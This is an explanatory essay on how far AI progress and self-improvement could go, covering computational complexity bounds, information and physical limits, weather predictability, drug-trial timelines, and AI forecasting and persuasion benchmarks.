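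Many researchers had expected the exponent ω to be 2, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in that value. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was less surprised by the actual value than by the existence of a proof that ω is above 2. He had expected such a proof to be almost as hard as solving the most famous open problem in his field. AI research improved the method in October and showed in November that the exponent could not go below 9/4, a limit that would also apply to a far more capable successor.

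Maier reports that OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum for each grid size. Multiplying two n-by-n grids takes at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. For n = 1,024, that is about 3 million. Strassen's method uses about 95 times as many, so no later method can reduce its count by more than a factor of about 95 at that size. The room for improvement may be much smaller. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is so large that it would save work only on grids far too large to exist.

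The theorem still allows many practical speedups. Chips spend time moving numbers as well as multiplying them, and AlphaEvolve found a faster kernel for training Gemini without lowering the exponent. The minimum applies to exact multiplication of any two grids, so a model that tolerates rounding, or whose grids are mostly zeros, may need less computation.

The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, has a limit much closer to current methods. The standard method, from the 1960s, takes about N × log N steps for N numbers. Aaronson reports another OpenAI proof, also from November, that the minimum grows roughly as N × √(log N). For a million numbers, log N is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the best possible method would be about 4.5 times as fast as the standard one, if we ignore constant factors.

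### The effect of 1,000 times more computing power

If the number of steps a method needs grows as n^k, then 1,000 times more computing power multiplies the largest n it can handle by 1000^(1/k). If the number of steps grows as 2^n, the extra power adds log₂ 1000, or just under 10, to the largest n.

| Cost of a problem of size n | Effect of 1,000 times more computing power |
|---|---|
| n | n grows 1,000-fold |
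| n^2 | n grows about 32-fold |
| n^2.25 | n grows about 22-fold |
| n^2.37 | n grows about 18-fold |
| n^3 | n grows 10-fold |
| 2^n | n grows by about 10 |

A company that can multiply grids of size 10,000 with the schoolbook method could reach 100,000 with 1,000 times more computing power. Switching to a method that takes n^2.25 steps would get it to about 215,000 with its existing computing power, if the new method had no large fixed overhead. But if the company's problem takes 2^n steps and it can handle n = 50, then 1,000 times more computing power gets it only to 60, and a million times more gets it to 70.

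A better algorithm can do much more for such a problem. If someone found one that took 2^(n/2) steps, the company could go from n = 50 to n = 100 without buying any chips. A self-improving system working on a problem whose steps grow exponentially would therefore gain more from research on algorithms than from faster hardware, provided that better algorithms exist, which only a proven minimum number of steps can rule out.

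### Minimum costs that nobody had proved

For decades, computer scientists thought that several minimums for the computing resources a task needs were very likely correct, though they had not proved them. In 2026, AI systems showed that some of these minimums were wrong.

The most important case is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. For instance, a condition might require that A is true, B is false or C is true. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. Faster methods exist, but until 2026 the running time of every known one still grew as a fixed number to the power of n. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, the same was true of every possible method.

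OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumed minimum running time for 3-SAT, in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an algorithm, found by an internal Claude model and checked in Lean, whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes another assumed minimum and lists two more refuted that year, one for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and one for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

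In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) still consider a weaker assumption plausible. Under this assumption, no method can solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other power of n below 1 in place of n^0.99. A method that took 2^(n/log n) steps, for example, would break the old hypothesis but not the weaker one.

The refutation has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a problem must be before OpenAI's algorithm does more than search through all the combinations. Even for the better of its two versions, the problem must have at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) explains that, in general, a result about how running time grows in the long run doesn't show the problem size at which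 the new method becomes faster, and this size may be far beyond any problem people could write down.

The largest open question of this type is P versus NP, which is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. "Quick" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. Most researchers believe the answer is no. Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Axios, 28 November 2026) still treated the problem as unsolved. Maier's *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (2026) explains that the problem is hard partly because three proven barriers rule out whole families of proof techniques.

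A "no" would show only that the number of steps needed to solve the hardest such problems grows faster than any fixed power of n. Intelligence could still find much faster algorithms within that limit. For example, n^(log₂ n) grows faster than any fixed power of n, but at n = 100 it is about 2 × 10¹³ steps, which a fast computer can do, whereas 2^n is about 10³⁰. Yampolskiy therefore goes too far when he argues that a "no" would mean some problems will always remain only approximately solvable and further gains will come from hardware instead of intelligence.

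The permanent, a quantity calculated from an n-by-n grid of numbers, shows how wide such a gap can be. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this proven minimum still grows more slowly than an exponential, while the best known method needs about 2^n operations. So a limit exists, but we don't know how close present methods are to it.

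### Games with a fixed best result

In noughts and crosses, neither player can do better than a draw against perfect play. The same kind of limit exists in any two-player game that must end and has no element of chance and no hidden information. The result is obvious in the final positions. A position one move earlier is a win for the player to move if some move wins, a draw if the best available move draws, and a loss if every move loses. Working backwards like this gives every position a fixed value, including the starting position.

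The calculation is easy for noughts and crosses but enormous for most other games. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta showed that perfect play from both sides ends in a draw. A program that follows their solution can't lose, so no successor can beat it. Chess also has a fixed value, but nobody has calculated it.

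Researchers can still measure how close a chess program is to perfect play in positions with seven or fewer pieces, because they have worked out the correct result of every such position. If a program's move preserves the best result in 99.9 percent of a sample of those positions, its successors can improve on only the other 0.1 percent. This test doesn't measure how well the program plays with all 32 pieces on the board.

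A program can be better than every human at a task without being close to the mathematical limit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against a program that was stronger than any professional. He exploited a weakness that a perfect player would not have, using a strategy that another program had discovered by searching for flaws in the first one's play.

The fixed value also assumes a perfect opponent. Against people who make mistakes, a better player can win more often by steering them towards positions they find difficult. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random guarantees an even result on average, but a player who notices that an opponent favours rock can win more than half of the rounds that aren't tied. Estimating how much an advanced AI could gain in a negotiation or a market therefore requires knowing how many mistakes the other side makes, which a theorem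 about perfect opponents doesn't cover.

### Answers that the data do not contain

Even a system with unlimited computing power may not have enough information. Someone who knows only that a coin is fair can't predict its tosses correctly more than half the time on average. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the best strategy is to always guess heads, which is correct 60 percent of the time in the long run.

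The same holds for predictions about people. Suppose 100 patients have identical medical records, and 70 of them will recover. A system given only the records has to make the same prediction for all of them, so even a more intelligent system can do no better than predict recovery and be right 70 times. A blood test could raise that score. Suppose it separates the patients into a group of 60, of whom 57 will recover, and a group of 40, of whom 13 will. Predicting recovery for the first group and no recovery for the second gives 57 + 27 = 84 correct predictions.

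A hospital could estimate this ceiling from its own data by collecting cases in which the available facts are the same and checking how often the outcomes differ. In practice no two detailed records match exactly, so it would have to group similar ones, and a better system might find a useful difference that the grouping hides. The estimate is therefore weaker than the proof for the coin, where the limit follows from the definition of the task.

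Another way to find an information limit is to count possibilities. In the game of twenty questions, each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so twenty answers can distinguish at most 2²⁰ of them, or about a million. A player needs at least 33 questions to be sure of identifying one person out of eight billion, however intelligent the player is.

These limits hold only for the task as defined, because more information can raise them. For example, an AI might be allowed to order the blood test or ask a better kind of question. Raising the limit for chaotic systems such as the weather would require extremely precise measurements.

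### Theorems about self-improvement itself

Some theorems are about self-improvement itself rather than a particular task. They are correct, but each depends on assumptions that may not fit real systems.

**Löb's theorem.** In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a result about any formal system T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that includes basic arithmetic. If T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true", then T can already prove X. A consistent system therefore can't prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem this creates for an AI that builds successors:

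1. The AI takes an action only after it has proved, in T, that the action is safe.
2. It wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.
3. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee that any action T proves safe really is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can supply this guarantee only for actions that the AI can already prove safe. The AI would have to check them one by one, which defeats the purpose of a cleverer successor.

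The AI could give its successor a weaker system than T, because T can be strong enough to prove that the weaker one is trustworthy. But then each generation has to use a weaker system than its parent. If the series has ten systems, the tenth generation can't approve an eleventh.

Löb's theorem is an obstacle only for systems that require proof, such as the Gödel machine. AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on tests instead, as do companies that release new models. Tests can be wrong, but the theorem doesn't prevent them from being right most of the time. It therefore doesn't prevent anyone from building a series of more capable systems, though it is a serious obstacle to proving that every later generation will keep the original goal.

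Yampolskiy describes a related difficulty, the procrastination paradox. If a system can prove that making a change later is as good as making it now, it may put the change off forever. This assumes that the system loses nothing by waiting. A system with a deadline, or one that values earlier rewards more than later ones, has a reason to act.

**Training without an outside signal.** Hector Zenil proved in 2026 that a model degenerates if it trains on its own output while the share of data from outside shrinks towards zero. It loses variety with each round, which is called model collapse, and its representation of the world drifts because nothing corrects it.

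The loss is easy to calculate if the "model" is just a bell curve. Each round, the model produces 100 numbers, and the bell curve that best fits them becomes the next model. On average, the variance (how widely the numbers spread) shrinks by 1 percent a round, leaving less than 1 percent of it after 500 rounds.

The assumption of no outside signal is strict enough to exclude even AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program from 2017 that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. The rules of chess determined who won each game, regardless of the program's own evaluation. A proof checker or a test that runs a program also provides an outside signal, and nearly all the self-improvement systems that Chen and colleagues surveyed rely on a signal of this sort. Zenil's theorem is a good argument against self-improvement with no outside signal, but AI companies are not building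 systems that work that way.

**Limited growth in complexity.** Yampolskiy also reports a proof by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney about a program that produces an improved successor, which produces another, and so on. You can describe the nth program completely by giving the first one and the instruction "run this for n rounds". Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so after a million rounds the latest program contains only about 20 bits of information that the first one did not, plus a fixed amount for the instruction.

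This proof also assumes that no information comes in from outside. A robot that looks around a room takes in far more than 20 bits. And a program can become much more useful without containing more information in this sense. The rules of checkers fit on a page and determine the perfect way to play, but Schaeffer's team needed years of computing to get from those rules to perfect play.

According to another theorem from 2026, a system that revises itself only internally stays within one computational level. Theorists sort problems into levels by what it would take to solve them. The first level contains everything that ordinary programs can solve. The second contains what programs could solve if they also had a device that answered the halting problem, and so on. The basic reason a self-revising program stays at its level is that a single program could simulate it and all its rewrites, so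 the rewrites can't solve anything that one program couldn't.

Real systems probably meet this assumption, since nobody knows how to build a device that solves the halting problem. But the limit is too high to matter much. Given enough time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could compute anything the world's largest data centre can. Yampolskiy cites a similar argument by the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann, who thinks that future machines will solve the problems people can solve, only much faster and more reliably. That would greatly change fields such as drug design and weapons research.

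Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the program's own work, so the program could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. The argument fails because it confuses what a program can do eventually with what it can do now. A student who can't solve an equation today may learn algebra and solve it next year. In a sense the student "could" solve it all along, but the year of learning still made a difference. Likewise, a system that rewrites itself to do a thousand-year calculation in an hour has become more capable for the people who use it.

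### Why complexity may be no barrier

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, made the best-known case against relying on such limits in the 2014 essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Branwen accepts the theorems but disputes the inference from "this problem is hard" to "AI can't become very powerful", which can fail in several ways.

Most theorems about how much computation a problem requires concern the worst case, which may never come up in practice. Chip designers routinely use programs that solve problems like 3-SAT with millions of variables. Searching through every combination would take far too long, but real circuits have a regular structure that the programs exploit. Similarly, the number of possible round trips through n cities grows faster than 2^n, yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a circuit board layout and proved that it was the shortest.

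An approximate answer is often good enough. If the direct road between two cities is never longer than a detour, a fairly quick method can always find a round trip through all the cities that is at most 50 percent longer than the shortest, and it usually does much better. But some problems are hard even to approximate closely. In 3-SAT, if each condition involves three different variables, setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no quick method can guarantee any fixed share above seven-eighths, even when all the conditions can be satisfied together.

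A system can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. The one-time pad is a cipher that mixes a message with a random key of the same length that is used only once. An eavesdropper who sees only the encrypted text can't recover the message, because every message of that length fits it equally well. But the eavesdropper could bribe someone who has the key, or read the message before its author encrypts it, so a proof that the cipher is unbreakable doesn't guarantee that its users are secure.

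A small advantage may also be enough to win. A chess player with a 64 percent chance of winning each game would win a match of 101 games more than 99 percent of the time. In business or war, a slightly better system could win most of the contests that matter even if it were far from perfect.

The limits also apply to people. If exponential difficulty prevented one mind from being much more capable than another, it should have prevented humans from being much more capable than chimpanzees. Hall observed that the two species have almost the same genes, but humans spread across the planet while chimpanzees became endangered. Complexity theory does not place the limit on science, engineering or persuasion just above the level humans have reached.

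These replies defeat the general argument that computational complexity makes an intelligence explosion impossible. They give less support to the claim that AI will surpass humans without limit at everything, because perfect play at noughts and crosses, the exponent 9/4 and the 33 questions remain limits. The argument from approximation also implies that some tasks leave little room for improvement. If a delivery company's routes are already within 2 percent of the shortest possible, its present software is good enough because so little is left to gain. Better software could shorten those routes by at most about 2 percent, although it might find a way to make some of the deliveries unnecessary.

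## Testing a goal for physical limits

A theorem can set an exact limit on a precisely defined task. Energy, time and what anyone can measure set the limits on goals such as cheaper computing, longer weather forecasts or new medicines, and where those limits lie is usually uncertain. Anyone judging a claim about such a goal has to estimate how far away the limit is.

### Six places where progress could level off

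Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists six kinds of limit that could end an intelligence explosion. The last column of the table adds what might get past each one.

| What runs out | Example | What might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | A perfect reasoner still needs experiments, and still loses a game that starts from a hopeless position | Nothing |
| Resources | The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars | Expansion into space |
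| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip | Another kind of computer |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network | Another kind of algorithm |
| Training data | Skills that nobody has put into words | New observations |
| The starting system | A flaw that the first AI can't correct in its successors | Outside help, or a different start |

Only the first is a ceiling in the strict sense. The others can stop one line of development while leaving room for another.

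Progress stops at the lowest limit, so that limit matters first. Suppose perfect silicon chips would allow a capability of 1,000 units, perfect neural networks 500 and the available data 80, but a flaw in the starting system holds it to 50. Better chips would not raise capability. Repairing the flaw would raise it to 80, the limit set by the data. Ord warns that people often picture an intelligence explosion ending in perfect rationality, although it could end far below that, and two explosions could end at different levels.

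The resource limit can also slow growth without stopping it. A civilisation that spreads through space at a constant speed reaches a volume proportional to the cube of the time elapsed. The volume added each year keeps rising, but each doubling of the total takes longer than the last, so growth that depends on new territory is slower than exponential. This corresponds to an exponent of 2/3 in the growth equation.

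### The room left in software

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, estimates how much further AI could go. It measures the distance in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For software the estimate is about 12 orders of magnitude. The reasoning goes like this:

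1. A human brain does roughly 10²⁴ arithmetic operations while learning over a lifetime.
2. GPT-6, then a future model, would need about 10²⁹ operations of training if the jump from GPT-4 matched the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If one operation is equally useful in both, the brain learns 10⁵ times as efficiently. That is 5 orders of magnitude.
4. The brain isn't optimal either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution had to fit the brain into a body. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for such improvements.
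5. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The third step is weak because it compares two learners that may not have learned the same things. A model that knows far more than any person should need more training, so part of the gap may reflect extra knowledge instead of waste. The fourth step contributes more than half of the total and rests mostly on judgement. An estimate of 12 orders of magnitude that could easily be 9 or 15 is uncertain by a factor of a thousand in each direction.

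The figure also doesn't show how capable such a system would be. On the capability index that Cunningham and colleagues used, tripling compute added about 7 points. Twelve orders of magnitude are about 25 triplings, or 176 points, which is 11 times the rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. But this extrapolates the trend far beyond anything measured, and it would mean little for a task limited by a lack of data.

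### Landauer's limit and the room left in chips

The estimate for chips has a firmer basis. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum heat = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. Erasing a bit forces two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The disorder lost inside the chip can't vanish, so it has to reappear outside as heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most roughly 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

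Forethought converts this into a limit on calculation by assuming that one arithmetic operation erases about ten bits. Two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, which loses 8 bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. One joule could then power 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Today's chips manage about 10¹³ per joule, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Forethought rounds this down to 6. Epoch AI estimated that current chip technology has room for a 200-fold gain, which is only about 2 of those orders of magnitude.

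The assumption that an operation erases ten bits is doubtful. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains several hundred logic gates, and if an operation erased 1,000 bits instead, the room for improvement would shrink by a factor of 100, to about 4.5 orders of magnitude. Reversible computing could increase that room. It arranges a calculation so that the machine can run it backwards, which avoids most erasures and so avoids Landauer's minimum. So far engineers have built only small experimental circuits of this kind.

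On chips that do 10¹³ operations per joule, a training run of 10²⁹ operations takes 2.8 billion kilowatt-hours, enough for about 250,000 American homes for a year. At Forethought's figure for Landauer's limit, the same run would take about 930 kilowatt-hours, which one such home uses in a month. The limit caps the amount of calculation per joule, so people could still do more calculation by using more energy. Cooling the chip lowers the minimum heat, but on Earth the electricity for the refrigerator cancels the saving.

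### The room left in chip production

More chips need more energy, so Forethought uses energy to estimate how far chip production could grow. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity in early 2025. If that share rose 100-fold and solar power on Earth increased the world's energy capture 3,000-fold, the energy available for AI chips would grow by a factor of 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the energy the sun emits would add 9 more orders of magnitude.

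These figures are closer to a physical maximum than to a forecast. A 3,000-fold increase in energy capture would take roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. The estimate also leaves out the factories and materials needed to make the chips. Capturing the sun's whole output would require surrounding it with collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, lists building Dyson spheres, curing ageing and uploading human brains among the things that even a superintelligence might be unable to do.

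### Distant limits and near ones

It is often easy to show that a physical limit exists, but the limit matters only if current technology is near it. The speed of light limits all travel, but it is irrelevant to aircraft designers because a passenger jet flies about a million times slower. Messages between London and New York are much closer to the limit. Light in a vacuum would make the round trip in about 37 milliseconds, and the fastest cable takes about 59, so no future network can save more than about 22 milliseconds, however intelligent its designer.

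The limits Forethought describes look distant at the recent pace of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that software improves about 3-fold a year, while computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold and spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold. The table shows how long it would take to reach the limits at those rates.

| Source of growth | Room left | Growth a year | Years until it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
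| Software | 10¹² | 3-fold | 25 |
| Chips, current technology | 200 | 1.5-fold | 13 |
| Chips, down to Landauer's limit | 10⁶ | 1.5-fold | 34 |
| Number of chips, with solar power on Earth | 10⁵ | 2.5-fold | 13 |

The comparison is rough because the room for better chips is a gain per joule, while the growth rate is a gain per dollar. But it shows that progress can reach a limit soon even if that limit is far beyond current capability. If AI made software progress ten times as fast, 25 years of improvement would take two and a half years. A very fast intelligence explosion should therefore meet physical limits soon, though perhaps at an extremely high level of capability. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to slow progress well before any singularity, but they consider it unknown at what point that will happen.

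### Why better measurements buy little forecast time

Outside computing, some limits are much closer. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state keep growing until they dominate what happens. The weather is the standard example, and a simple formula shows why extra accuracy helps so little:

useful forecast time = doubling time of errors × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

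Suppose thermometers are off by 0.1 degrees, errors double every day, and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 6.4 degrees. That takes six doublings, so the forecast is good for six days. Thermometers ten times as accurate add only 3.3 days, and thermometers a thousand times as accurate add ten. A forecast for a particular day a year from now would need measurements more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as accurate. Predicting that July will be warmer than January doesn't require that accuracy, because averages don't depend on the details that chaos makes unpredictable.

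In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that forecasts have a limit that better instruments can't remove, though this formula implies no such limit. Errors in small features, such as a single thundercloud, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as a storm system, and then spread to the larger scales. Observing ever smaller features therefore extends the forecast by less and less. If the first improvement adds four days, the next two, the next one, and so on, perfect instruments would add only eight days in all. The same kind of sum made infinitely many rounds fit into four years in Solomonoff's example, but here it limits the forecast.

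The familiar two-week limit came from a different calculation. According to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025), Jule Charney and colleagues found in 1966 that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model, and they extrapolated the limit from that rate. Lorenz's own model left out important atmospheric processes, so it illustrates chaos well but is a poor basis for estimating the limit. Estimates from later models are about 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

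Vonich and Hakim questioned the two-week limit using GraphCast, a weather model that learned from decades of past weather. They worked backwards from what had happened:

1. Run GraphCast from the best available estimate of the weather on a given date.
2. Compare the forecast with the real weather that followed.
3. Calculate which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and make them.
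4. Repeat, gradually lengthening the forecast.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The changes were about as large as ordinary errors in estimates of the weather, yet they cut the error in ten-day forecasts by 86 percent on average and by at least 77 percent in every case. In 61 of these cases, which they calculated more precisely, the forecasts had some skill for 33 days and practical value for 27.5 days.

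Nobody can use this method to forecast, because finding the right starting state requires knowing the weather that follows. It is also unclear whether the changes corrected errors in the measurements or made up for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast.

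Their follow-up makes the second explanation more plausible. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting weather alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. We therefore can't tell from a good fit to past weather whether the starting weather or the model was wrong. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting weather only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64 percent to 10 percent, so the accepted changes are more likely to be real corrections.

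The main dispute is whether small-scale errors matter as much as Lorenz thought. GraphCast divides the world into cells about 110 kilometres wide at the equator, so it can't represent a thundercloud. Critics can say that its forecasts last 30 days only because it leaves out the small-scale errors that would ruin a real forecast. Vonich and Hakim answer that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, which includes thunderclouds, and that this suggests small errors affect the large-scale weather only weakly. If they are right, the two-week limit is too low. But GraphCast is still chaotic. The difference between two nearly identical runs doubles about once a day, so extending a forecast from two weeks to four would require a starting state about 16,000 times as accurate.

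### Trials that take years

Medicine has a different constraint, because a drug needs time to work in the body. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, is one of the most advanced drugs found with AI. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) reports that the first patient in its Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval, received a dose on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

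Thinking faster doesn't help much in testing such a drug. Suppose untreated patients lose 240 millilitres of lung capacity a year and the drug halves the loss. After a year, treated patients have lost 120 millilitres less than untreated ones. After a month the difference is only 10 millilitres, and detecting a difference a twelfth as large takes 144 times as many patients. A trial that needed 500 people for a year would need 72,000 for a month, far more than doctors could recruit for a rare disease. Even that trial would miss any side effect that takes a year to appear.

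These years are a speed constraint rather than a ceiling, since a slow trial can still lead to an excellent drug. Some are easier to remove than others. Companies can recruit patients and regulators can review results faster, and researchers may find a blood test that predicts within a few weeks how much a patient will decline over a year. But to prove that the test is reliable, researchers must follow some patients for the full year.

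AI can also increase the number of successful drugs without shortening any trial. If better design raised the success rate from one candidate in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many medicines, but each would take just as long to reach patients. If discovery takes four years and testing takes eight, instant discovery would cut the total from 12 years to eight. Anyone who claims that AI will bring decades of medical progress in a year therefore has to explain how testing would change as well.

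### How far simulation can replace experiment

Simulation is the obvious way to avoid slow experiments, and it works best where people already know the rules. A chess program needs no physical board, and engineers can check most of a circuit before a factory makes it. But nobody knows all the rules that govern a diseased lung, so a simulator has to learn them from patient data. This can take decades of observations. GraphCast, for example, forecasts the weather far faster than traditional models do, but it was trained on records from 1979 to 2015 and becomes unstable when run for more than about 45 days.

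The same problem arises in robotics on a smaller scale. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives the example of a robot arm that keeps missing a grasp because its internal model counts a light touch as a firm hold. Practising inside that model would reinforce the error. Data from real contact can correct the model and make simulated practice useful again. But each real attempt takes robot time, wears down the gripper, and may need a person to put the object back. An attempt can also break the object, and undoing a software change won't repair it.

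An imperfect simulator can still make most experiments unnecessary. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate drugs work, and a simulator judges 95 percent of candidates correctly, whether they work or not. It will select 95 drugs that work and 495 that don't. Testing those 590 in the laboratory takes about a seventeenth of the work of testing all 10,000. The tests are still needed because about five out of every six drugs the simulator selects don't work.

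A powerful search makes such errors worse, because it also finds candidates that score well only through the simulator's mistakes. Vonich and Hakim's use of a second weather model suggests a partial safeguard: researchers can require two independently built simulators to agree before they spend money on an experiment. This helps only if the simulators have different faults, and two trained on data from the same patients may have the same ones.

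### The claim that people are already near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe some limits lie just above human performance. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that computers beat people easily at chess because chess rewards speed, while few real-world tasks do. They argue that many tasks instead have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance makes some mistakes unavoidable, and that people already do about as well at them as anyone could. Their two testable predictions are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

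Even a perfect forecaster has some error when an event is uncertain. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance given everything anyone could know. Under squared error, a common way to score forecasts, a forecaster who says 70 percent has an average error of 0.21, and one who says 60 percent has an average of 0.22. No AI could reduce the second forecaster's average error by more than 0.01. But that small difference can be worth a lot of money. If a ticket that pays a dollar when the event happens sells for 60 cents, a trader who knows the true chance makes an average profit of 17 percent by buying it. People can therefore be near the limit on squared error and still steadily lose money to a slightly better forecaster.

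**Forecasting.** Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs the best direct comparison, between a team of the ten best AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores, where zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
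| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last difference is far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result. Several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline.

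Another difficulty is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on some of its questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 forecasters would have scored better by repeating that price, and that none reliably beat it. Equal scores on those questions may therefore show only that people and machines use the price about equally well.

So far, these results don't settle the dispute, because both sides should expect AI to reach human level. They disagree about what happens after that, which Scott Alexander proposes as the test in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). If AI levels off at the standard of the best people, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too, but if it keeps improving, they are probably wrong. He expects good evidence within a year and a decisive answer within two. The change from spring to summer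 is too small to show whether AI is levelling off or still improving.

A bot can also be valuable if its judgement is no better than a person's. Alexander's bot forecast of whether colds would become half as common by 2040 cost $8 and took five minutes, and a human superforecaster gave about the same answer. A company that can ask a thousand such questions a day has an advantage.

**Persuasion.** The evidence against a limit at human level is stronger here. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 conversations in which AI systems or people tried to change someone's mind by text. The table shows how many more points AI moved opinions, on a scale of 0 to 100, than each group of human persuaders did.

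| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. None of the 275 people tested was reliably more persuasive than the AI. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

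AI's lead came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People had been near the limit for someone who types at human speed, and a faster writer could exceed it. Narayanan and Kapoor had treated speed as unimportant for most tasks, which was wrong for persuasion by text.

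Their actual prediction has not been falsified, because it concerned persuading people to act against their own interests. They had already objected to tests that use charitable gifts, since people often give voluntarily. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published on the forum LessWrong, treats the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting. Falsifying the persuasion prediction would require evidence that AI can, for example, talk people into a bad investment more often than a skilled fraudster can.

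### Limits set by the environment

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence develops and works only in a particular body, environment and culture, and that these put a hard limit on what a mind can achieve. A person with an exceptional brain who grew up alone in the wild would not invent calculus. On this view, upgrading an AI's brain soon stops helping if its surroundings stay the same.

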